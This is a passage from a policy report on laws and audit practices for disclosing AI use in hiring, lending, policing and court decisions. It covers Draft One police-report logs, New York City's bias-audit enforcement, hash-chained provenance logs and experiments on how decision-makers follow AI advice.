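Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January. An interim draft from October 2026 would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. A recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger a similar presumption in the August draft, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Under the October draft, an employer could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

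Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this presumption "conflates correlation with causation". Crenshaw argues that it would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as the system, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

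How often a presumption based on agreement is right depends on what counts as influence. In the invented licensing office from the replay test, 194 decisions matched the tool's output. Officers had copied the tool in about 170 of these, and it had changed the outcome in about 34. The presumption would be right for 88 per cent of the matching decisions if influence means that the officer relied on the tool, but for only 18 per cent if it means that the tool changed the outcome.

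The statute seems closer to the first meaning, since it counts scoring, ranking and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Crenshaw is right that agreement alone is weak evidence. But the employer has the evidence that could settle the matter and the applicant has none, which is a good reason to make the employer produce it.

### What applicants and borrowers must be told

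Colorado requires two notices. Before using a covered tool, an organisation must tell people that it uses one, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and the data it used, how to correct factual errors, and how to ask for human review, which the organisation must provide where commercially reasonable. A lender's adverse action notice can serve as the second notice if it contains the required information.

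California requires more of the explanation before the decision. The business must describe what the tool produces, how the business uses the output and what part a person plays. Afterwards, people can ask what the output was and how the business used it. Businesses must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. There is an exception for tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. This exception could cover much of the hiring software discussed earlier.

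The EU AI Act will go further than Article 22 because it also covers systems that only assist with decisions. Its high-risk uses include filtering job applications and assessing credit. Organisations that use high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people, and employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably cannot use it before then.

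Under another part of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An agency could therefore omit the label after a nominal review, and readers could not tell.

### Police reports

Two American states have rules for AI-written police reports, and neither requires proof that AI influenced anything. Since May 2025, Utah has required any police report written wholly or partly by generative AI to include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to adopt a similar policy. The report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote it wholly or partly, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed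 it and that its facts are true. Agencies must also keep the first AI draft.

The disclosure reaches everyone who reads the report, including supervisors, prosecutors and any defence lawyers who receive a copy, so it is more useful than a notice on a police website. A defence lawyer who sees it also knows to ask for the draft and the body-camera footage.

Neither law would have exposed the face searches described earlier, because an officer who gets a name from facial recognition and then types "identified through investigative means" has not used AI to write the report. These state laws also do not bind federal officers, such as the immigration agent in Judge Ellis's footnote.

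England and Wales have no equivalent national standard. JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025) warns that 43 police forces are experimenting with AI without common rules on transparency, and proposes a national body to set mandatory standards. It mentions AI tools that drafted witness statements from body-camera audio and wrongly placed an officer at the scene. Some American prosecutors now refuse statements drafted this way.

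### Courts ask more of lawyers than of judges

Some American courts and individual judges require lawyers to disclose AI use, including the federal court in the Texas illegal-voting case, but no single rule requires it of every lawyer. In every federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that its legal arguments have a proper basis, and judges can punish those who submit invented cases. Yu and Hutson classified about 27 per cent of the relevant opinions in their sample as concerning the use of AI in legal proceedings. They found that courts mostly relied on existing law to resolve AI disputes of all kinds.

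Judges work under looser rules. The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to release it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Litigants therefore can't check whether a judge has followed it. The office told Senator Grassley that judges are accountable for all work they do with AI.

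Individual judges fill the gap with policies for their own staff, which differ widely. Judge Neals bans AI for research and drafting. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, uses it for tasks up to and including first drafts of orders and has written guidelines for her chambers. Judge Rodriguez's staff must get his approval for each new tool and check AI-generated content in a legal database. Policies like these help judges find out how their staff use AI, but they don't give the parties that information.

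England treats judges and lawyers more evenly. Under its judicial guidance, judges generally do not have to disclose AI use, and lawyers generally have no reason to mention AI they have used responsibly, though a judge may ask them to confirm that they checked the results. The Illinois Supreme Court has a similar policy, in effect since January 2025, which allows judges, court staff and lawyers to use AI and advises against requiring disclosure in court filings. On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a permanent committee of 18 members to study AI and develop safeguards for its use in courts.

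National rules in the United States may not come soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were moving towards shelving the federal courts' rulemaking project. Critics objected to the burden on lawyers, and the officials struggled to define AI and keep pace with it. The EU, by contrast, has legislated. Its AI Act lists systems intended to help judges research or apply the law as high-risk, so from December 2027 some European litigants should learn when a court has used one.

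If disclosure is meant to prompt checking, judges' orders need it at least as much as lawyers' briefs. There is a case for asking less of judges, because judicial independence depends partly on private deliberation and an appeals court can test the reasons a judge publishes. But the opponent and the judge both have a chance to notice an invented case in a lawyer's brief before it does harm, whereas a judge's order that cites one may already be in force, as in Mississippi.

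### Compliance in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of the hiring rules. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about automated tools. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audit reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although a reported 98 per cent use such tools. That comparison somewhat exaggerates non-compliance, because not every tool meets New York City's definition and not every company uses one for jobs there.

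New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These cases are only suspected and the group of companies is small, so they don't give a citywide rate of non-compliance, but they do show that the department's reviews missed many potential violations.

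DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how complaints were handled. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Even a working helpline would miss most violations, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose AI use.

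The department promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A separate state audit in 2026 found a related weakness in how the city oversees its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the annual list published in March had a record number of tools. A longer list could mean better reporting, more AI use, or both.

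### Why silence cannot be read

*Null Compliance* takes its title from cases where an employer's website has neither an audit nor a notice. The employer might not use a hiring tool, might use one that it considers outside the law, or might be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The study found audits for 18 of 391 employers, so the share of covered employers that published one could be anywhere from under 5 per cent, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100 per cent, if only those 18 did.

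For the same reason, an applicant can learn almost nothing from an employer's silence. Suppose half of employers screen with AI and 5 per cent of those publish an audit. Among employers that publish nothing, 49 per cent still use AI, barely less than the 50 per cent among all employers. Silence would be reassuring if 90 per cent of AI users published, because only 9 per cent of the silent employers would then be using AI.

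Some employers disclose nothing because the law unexpectedly led them to stop using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that this had happened even without enforcement. Others have reasons to interpret the law in their own favour. A published audit may show that a tool disadvantages Black applicants, which could help someone sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500, though fines can accumulate daily. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that employers that disclose their use of AI may also lose applicants' trust.

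If every employer above a certain size filed a short declaration, it would be easier to tell why some disclose nothing. Each employer would state that it uses no scoring tool, uses one that it considers exempt, or uses one that the law covers. Those claiming an exemption would have to give the reason. Employers could still lie, but a false declaration is much easier to prove than a bad-faith reading of "substantially assist", and a regulator could check a random sample against vendors' customer lists.

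### Burden, vague definitions and boilerplate

Business groups want more time to comply with Colorado's rules. Crenshaw asks for at least 12 months after the final rules are published, which may happen only weeks before they take effect. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the promise isn't binding, and the state has published no estimate of the costs. Employers would also have to name every source of an applicant's data, including sources that a vendor's supplier used. Crenshaw argues this may be impossible for some businesses and proposes disclosing only categories such as "public records".

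The complaint about timing is fair, though employers get some protection under the law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must give them 60 days to fix a violation where that is possible, and the law doesn't create a new right for individuals to sue. The complaint about naming sources is less convincing from the applicant's point of view. If a data broker has confused an applicant with someone of the same name who has a conviction, the applicant needs to know which broker it was, and being told only "public records" won't help. Employers also can't check a vendor's data if they can't trace it. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging stronger rules.

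CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objects that "non-de minimis factor" is vague and sets a much lower threshold than California's. That is true, but a narrow test is also easier to avoid. New York's regulations are fairly precise about weights, and an employer can escape them by changing the weights or how it describes them. The police laws avoid this problem by requiring disclosure whenever AI is used in a report, whatever its influence. A hiring law could similarly require disclosure whenever a tool has scored an applicant. Software records can usually show whether a tool produced a score, but rarely how much the score influenced the decision.

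A broad duty to disclose encourages boilerplate. If every employer posts "we may use automated tools", applicants learn little and soon stop reading. Colorado's second notice is meant to be more specific. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, and an organisation that could not explain how the tool influenced a decision would be in breach. Yet one of the sample notices includes the phrase "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", which any employer could paste into every rejection, including those where the review was nominal.

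Published figures can be uninformative too. New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. Each job shows a large gap, but the merged figures show equal rates, with 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women selected.

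An auditor with access to the employer's files can test whether a notice is boilerplate. Suppose one reviewer spent 20 minutes on an application and another approved a batch of rejections at four seconds each. If the applicants in both cases received the same sentence about human review, whoever wrote it did not check what the reviewers had done.

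## Logs, retained drafts and digital traces

An auditor can compare a notice with what each reviewer did only if some system recorded the reviewers' work. A provenance log records, as the work happens, which tool produced what, from which inputs, and what a person then changed. A watermark can at most link a passage to a model, while a good log also shows who asked for the passage and what they did with it.

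### What a log should hold

In this report's first example, a licensing officer pasted a driver's file into a chatbot, changed one phrase in the refusal it produced, and signed it. A full log of that decision would look something like this.

| Field | Example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Chatbot, version 3.2 | Rerun the case on the same version |
| User | Officer 417 | Question the right person |
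| Time | Draft at 10:02, signature at 10:09 | Set an upper limit on reading time |
| Input | The driver's file and the officer's question | See what the tool was asked and what it never received |
| Output | "Refuse", with three reasons | Compare with the signed reasons |
| Later edits | One phrase changed | Distinguish review from signing |
| Final decision | Refused | Count how often officers depart from the tool |

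The officer's question can be the most revealing field in the log. Someone who types "Give me three reasons to refuse this driver" has probably already decided, which is less clear if they type "Should this driver keep the licence?"

Sachan and colleagues propose a similar record for business lending. It would include the prompt, the response, the model's name, an explanation of the model's answer, the expert's identity and final decision, and the computer's address. They do not list the expert's changes to the model's text, which an auditor would need to detect nominal review.

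A saved chat is a simpler log. In *LLMography*, Bousmah (2026) used an OpenAI model to analyse the AI conversations of 19 engineering students and score how far each student had directed the work. The average score was 86.8 out of 100. The software labelled 14 conversations as co-produced by student and AI, and none as too poorly documented to assess. But the scores are a model's estimates, and students who volunteer their transcripts probably have little to hide. Bousmah also warns that a transcript may be incomplete because the user edited it, shared only part of it, or did some of the work in another tool.

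### A hash chain in three entries

An office under audit that keeps its own log could rewrite it. A hash chain makes that harder. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

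A toy version can be worked by hand. To fingerprint an entry, we add up its letters, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. We then multiply the previous fingerprint by three, add the letter total, and keep the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint counts as 0.

| Entry | Content | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool's output | REFUSE | 74 | 3 × 0 + 74 = 74 | 74 |
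| 2. Officer's edits | NONE | 48 | 3 × 74 + 48 = 270 | 70 |
| 3. Final decision | REFUSE | 74 | 3 × 70 + 74 = 284 | 84 |

Suppose a manager later changes NONE to MANY to make it look as if the officer revised the draft. The letters of MANY add up to 53, so the second fingerprint should now be 75, but the log still shows 70. If the manager changes that to 75 as well, the third fingerprint is wrong, because 3 × 75 + 74 is 299, which gives 99 instead of 84. Deleting the second entry would also leave a mismatch, because the third fingerprint would then have to be 96.

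A manager who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every fingerprint after the change. The resulting chain, 74, 75, 99, is as consistent as the original. The office therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, for example to the appeals tribunal every evening. If the tribunal holds 84 and the log now ends in 99, someone has altered the log. The outside copy also reveals whether a manager has deleted the last entry, which breaks no link in the chain. It does not protect against changes made before the evening message is sent.

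The toy example has only 100 possible fingerprints, so anyone could invent a false entry that fits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 64 characters long, and nobody has published a practical way to invent a matching entry for those. Sachan and colleagues propose storing the fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold copies of, and keeping anonymised copies of the files elsewhere in case someone damages the originals. For a licensing office, a daily email to the tribunal would be cheaper and serve much the same purpose.

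A chain cannot reveal that something was never logged. If the officer had first asked a chatbot on a private phone, the office's log would contain the same three entries with the same fingerprints. A chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was made.

### How Draft One writes a police report

The most closely examined records of AI drafting come from Draft One, a program that Axon, the American maker of Tasers and body cameras, sells to police. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can ask for a draft five minutes later. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and may type or dictate further details. The program then writes a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words, with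 bracketed gaps for details missing from the audio. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or pastes it into the police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that the program uses a variant of ChatGPT and works only from the audio, not the video.

Police departments can turn on settings meant to make officers read the AI-written draft. One requires officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, but moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can pass without correcting anything. Another inserts absurd sentences that the officer has to remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer can find these sentences by skimming. Techdirt's *Axon stories* mention an AI-written report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into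 a frog, and skimming would catch that error too. Finding a plausible error, such as a threat attributed to the wrong person, requires comparing the draft with the recording.

### What EFF found, and Axon's reply

In July 2025, EFF, which opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Axon's report-writing program, Draft One. It had obtained reports, emails, settings and logs from police departments and studied Axon's manuals. EFF found that Draft One didn't save its first draft or any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window, there was no way to tell the program's words from the officer's except by relying on the officer's memory.

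It was also hard to tell which reports the program had helped write. The logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all users or all reports. An auditor might have to open hundreds of officers' logs one by one. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months because it required a disclosure at the end of each one and could search for "Draft One".

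An Axon product manager explained the missing drafts at a public discussion by saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One produces text that the officer did not write. This is a good reason to keep the first draft, but a weaker reason to keep every later version. The manager's remark supports EFF's view that Axon omitted the drafts deliberately, but it doesn't show that Axon wanted to hide bad reports, since Axon may only have wanted to spare its customers work.

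In response to an inquiry about Draft One, Axon said its safeguards make the program's use "visible at every stage". A disclosure at the end of a report shows that AI was used, but not which sentences it wrote. In Lafayette, which required no disclosure, it was hard to see even that AI had been used.

### What has changed since

Axon's 2026 guide describes a report that shows Draft One use across a department, which resolves one of EFF's main complaints. It also describes a feature, scheduled for December 2025, that keeps the original, unedited draft, as California's SB 524 now requires. The feature does not keep edited versions, is available only in the United States, and is off until a department turns it on. Depending on the settings, the system either deletes the draft along with the recordings it was based on or keeps it indefinitely.

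The newer logs can reveal some kinds of evasion. By default, Draft One blocks reports about felonies or arrests, though a department can allow these reports. The log records the incident type the officer entered with each request, so an auditor can see when an officer entered "felony", was blocked, and tried again with "misdemeanor".

According to the guide, officers who paste the text into another company's records system can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the program asks them to sign. A request without a signature therefore does not prove that the officer discarded the draft. The guide also says that officers can delete the disclosure from the end of a report. A keyword search like the one in Palm Beach County would then miss the report, although the log would still show the request.

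### Comparing the draft, the report and the video

An auditor can compare the first draft, the final report and the video to work out who introduced an error. The traffic stop in this table is invented, but EFF raises the first problem in it, asking whether the program might mistake a "yeah" that only means "I'm listening" for a confession.

| Video | First draft | Final report | Likely explanation |
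|---|---|---|---|
| The driver says "yeah" while the officer talks | The driver admitted taking the bag | Same as the draft | The program made an error and the officer let it through |
| The driver's hands stay on the wheel | Nothing about hands | The driver raised a fist | The officer added a false claim |
| The bag is on the back seat | A gap for the bag's location | The bag was on the back seat | The officer added a correct detail |
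| The driver asks for a lawyer | The driver asked for a lawyer | Nothing about a lawyer | The officer removed an important fact |

Without the first draft, the auditor could not tell the first two rows apart, because both would appear as false statements in a signed report. The last row would look like an oversight, although the officer had deleted a sentence from the draft. Without the video, the auditor could see that the officer had changed the text but not whether the changes made it more accurate. Video has limits too, because an officer may see something outside the camera's view.

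The first draft can also include details that the officer typed or dictated beforehand, and in Axon's own records system it draws on whatever the officer has already entered in the report. The log shows that the officer supplied extra details, but not what they were. If the first draft contained the raised fist, an auditor could not tell whether the program invented it or the officer supplied it.

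Axon already makes part of this comparison. According to its *FAQ* (2025), a language model compares drafts with submitted reports from participating departments and summarises the changes, such as added evidence or corrected witness statements. Axon uses the summaries to improve the product. They could also show an auditor how much officers typically change, but Axon removes names and other identifying details, so the summaries would be of little use in investigating a particular case. As of June 2025, the date of the FAQ, Axon could study officers' edits this way, but departments could not yet retrieve the drafts to do so themselves.

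### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act will make such records compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that these systems must be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* adds that suppliers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute explains that organisations using the systems must do the same. In both cases the period must suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short.

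None of these duties applies yet. For uses such as hiring and credit, they start on 2 December 2027, with the Act's other high-risk rules. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The duties were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so companies still lack an official standard for what an adequate log contains.

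The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. These logs must show when each search took place, which database the system used, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Such a log would reveal a face search that the arrest report left out. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* lists these items as the minimum for every high-risk system, but the Act does not require them for hiring or credit software. A supplier of hiring software might therefore comply with a log that shows the candidate's score but not whether the recruiter opened the CV.

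The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with most disputes. Derek Mobley's lawyers asked for a class action more than three years after he sued. Courts can require companies to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is likely, but that doesn't help an applicant who learns about the software a year later, when the logs may already be deleted. The Act gives regulators access to these logs but doesn't give applicants direct access, as datenschutz notizen notes.

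### Traces that nobody planned as a log

Even when an institution keeps no provenance log, the tool's supplier may have one. In August 2024 a Politico reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with Axon's Draft One. The department couldn't identify them, and Axon first told it to go through individual users' logs. According to EFF, Axon then said that it tracked these reports internally, exported the list, and later supplied code so that the department could export the list itself. An auditor who is told that no record exists should therefore ask the vendor as well.

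Contracts and invoices show what an institution bought. EFF's guide to requesting Draft One records includes a purchase agreement in which the sheriff's office in Monroe County, New York, added the program to its existing Axon services. But Draft One did not appear in the officers' logs that EFF received from the same office. Someone with only the agreement might have assumed that deputies were using the program, though the deputies sampled apparently were not. A log from the police in Bishop, California, is much better evidence of use, because it shows that a particular officer requested a draft and signed the statement on 6 February 2025.

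Another institution's files can also reveal AI use. The police in Campbell, California, released an email showing that San Francisco's police were testing Draft One in October 2024, about eight months before the San Francisco Standard confirmed it.

Document histories show how a text was written. If a 600-word set of reasons appears in a file in a single second, somebody pasted it, though possibly from a colleague's email. Resch advises lawyers to check the names and properties of image files for words such as "enhanced" or "upscale". Earlier versions sometimes survive only in other people's files, as with the Mississippi order that Judge Wingate removed from the docket.

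Browser histories and network logs can show that an officer's computer connected to a chatbot's website minutes before the officer signed a decision. Because the connection is encrypted, a network log normally won't contain the question or the answer. None of the cases described so far was discovered this way, perhaps because outsiders rarely get such logs and employers seldom publish what they find in them.

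Chat logs are the most informative trace, since they contain both the question and the answer. In 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His questions included why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The release showed that a minister's prompts can count as official records, although Kyle's did not involve a decision about an individual. In the case of the cancelled American grants, the ChatGPT material came out only after a judge's order.

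Getting records often takes money and some knowledge of the system. EFF cut its Palm Beach County request to ten reports after seeing the estimated cost for thousands. The public can learn Campbell's Draft One settings but can't read the reports, because California exempts police reports from public disclosure. Defendants have stronger means of getting records than the public, but Resch advises them to demand early that police preserve drafts, discarded outputs and logs, and to ask which records the software creates by default. A general request for "all reports" won't produce drafts that weren't attached to a report.

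### Private phones, deletion and privilege

Most of these traces are missing when the official uses a private phone. The connection does not pass through the employer's network, the chatbot account belongs to the official, and the official can delete the conversation. Strict logging could encourage this, because staff who dislike having every edit recorded can do the same work on their own phones.

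Deletion can also be routine. Axon deletes temporary copies within six hours in one Draft One feature, which learns a department's style rules. Deleting material can protect sensitive information. A log that stores every input duplicates every file, including medical histories and victims' names, so a thief who reached it would have everything in one place. An office could reduce this risk by deleting the text after a fixed period and keeping its fingerprint, which would show whether a copy of the draft produced later was genuine.

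Fingerprints are less private when the original data is short. Sachan and colleagues would put separate fingerprints of the expert's identity number and computer address on the shared record. If staff numbers have five digits, anyone who can read that record could calculate all 100,000 possible fingerprints and find the match, unless the office mixes a secret value into each calculation.

American courts generally protect judges' private deliberations, including discussions with clerks about how to decide a case, and the federal freedom of information law does not cover the courts. A judge could plausibly argue that a clerk's prompts about a pending case deserve the same protection. Disclosing full logs might also discourage judges from testing ideas they later reject. A court could disclose only the tool, the date and the task, as Judge McNall did voluntarily in the British tax case. A senior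 judge could then examine the prompts in private if a party showed good reason to suspect an error.

Even a complete log may show only that an officer used the tool, not that it influenced the decision, since an officer who signs the refusal it recommended may have reached the same answer from the file. The office could test for influence by having officers record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output. If an officer enters "grant", reads the recommendation and then signs a refusal, the change is direct evidence of influence. Recording provisional decisions takes extra time, and some officers would enter whatever they expected the tool to recommend. The method would be practical for a random sample of cases, as long as officers did not know in advance which ones the office would examine.

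## What concealment does to oversight

Few offices ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see a tool's output, so most of what researchers know about how software advice changes decisions comes from experiments in which they control who sees the advice. A signed decision implies that the signer judged the case, which ranged from largely true to barely true in these experiments.

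### People who copied a biased tool

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened job candidates. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked that person. In every remaining round, participants had to favour one group by two to one.

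Participants received no advice in the first round. In the next three, they also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made these up, with varying amounts of racial bias, and based the moderate bias on what they had measured in three real language models. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| Advice shown | Advice favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
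|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extremely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely biased towards the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only about one time in ten. They were also poor judges of how much the advice affected them. Those who said it had not been important still shifted by about 49 percentage points when it strongly contradicted racial stereotypes about the job, though by only 4 points when it strongly matched them. An official who tells an auditor that they looked at the tool's answer but it made no difference may therefore sincerely believe this and be mistaken.

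The experiment made it easy to follow the advice, however. Four of the five candidates were equally good, so a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. Participants also couldn't spot bias in a single list of five, because it shows only across many lists. The study therefore doesn't show that people would choose a plainly worse candidate because an AI recommended them.

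*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed bad advice even with the image in front of them. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced group rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly. These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, since right ones probably raised the first figure in each pair.

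### Judges who overruled a risk score

A trial in a real court found a much weaker effect. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person without a deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave judges a recommendation from a risk score in 948 randomly chosen hearings and withheld it in 943. A simple formula calculates the score from the person's age and criminal history.

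Judges agreed with the formula's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when they saw it and 69.9 per cent when they did not. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so the 75.5 per cent figure alone would overstate how much judges deferred to it. When the formula called for cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation still released 48 per cent of people without cash bail.

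The judges had good reason to depart from the formula. The researchers estimate that following it in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judges made, mainly by imposing bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. But seeing the score did not make the judges' own decisions more accurate.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this field and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find little sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and in one study the scores' influence shrank over time. But judges who overrule a score don't always improve on it. In the same study, departures from the score tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm while others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state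 addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct.

### Doctors with a language model

Most of the evidence on advice from language models comes from studies of doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access must have either failed to get its best answers or declined to use them. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which it did help doctors a little.

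Experience seems to matter here, as it did with the mammograms. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments by trying to train a classifier to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The classifier did no better than chance, with an F1 of 57 per cent, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The same result is less reassuring for an auditor, because if notes written with and without AI help look alike, nobody can tell from the notes that AI was used.

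A plausible reading of these studies is that people follow a tool when they have little else to go on, and resist it when they have experience or information that it lacks. A bail judge can see the defendant, whereas a recruiter with a minute per CV has only the information the software had. But no single experiment compared these settings, and in all of the studies people used the advice openly. Someone who uses a chatbot in secret might check its answer more carefully for fear of exposure, or less carefully because nobody will ask about it.

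### Appealing against the wrong thing

Suppose the taxi driver appeals the refusal that a chatbot wrote. The file contained a passenger's complaint and a later letter withdrawing it, but the chatbot's draft cites the complaint and not the withdrawal. The driver's lawyer assumes that the officer read both and argues that the withdrawal deserved more weight. The tribunal replies that weighing the evidence is the officer's job and dismisses the appeal.

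A lawyer who knew about the chatbot would ask whether it had received the second letter and whether the officer had read it. If neither happened, the officer ignored relevant evidence, which is usually a much better ground of appeal than giving it too little weight. Tribunals defer to officials because they assume an official considered the file. When the chatbot's role is concealed, they defer even if no official did.

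Concealing AI involvement does less harm when the error is visible. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or fact. Anyone can check an invented case against a database, but a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft points to it. Mississippi's lawyers could list the false names in Judge Wingate's order without knowing that AI was involved. They would have had a harder time identifying the error if the order had merely left out their best argument.

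When decision-makers disclose how they used AI, outsiders can examine the tool as well as the result. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described in two opinions how he had consulted language models about the meaning of words. Because he did, *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, could use the opinions as case studies of how a chatbot's design shapes what a judge takes from it.

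### Faults that pass for carelessness

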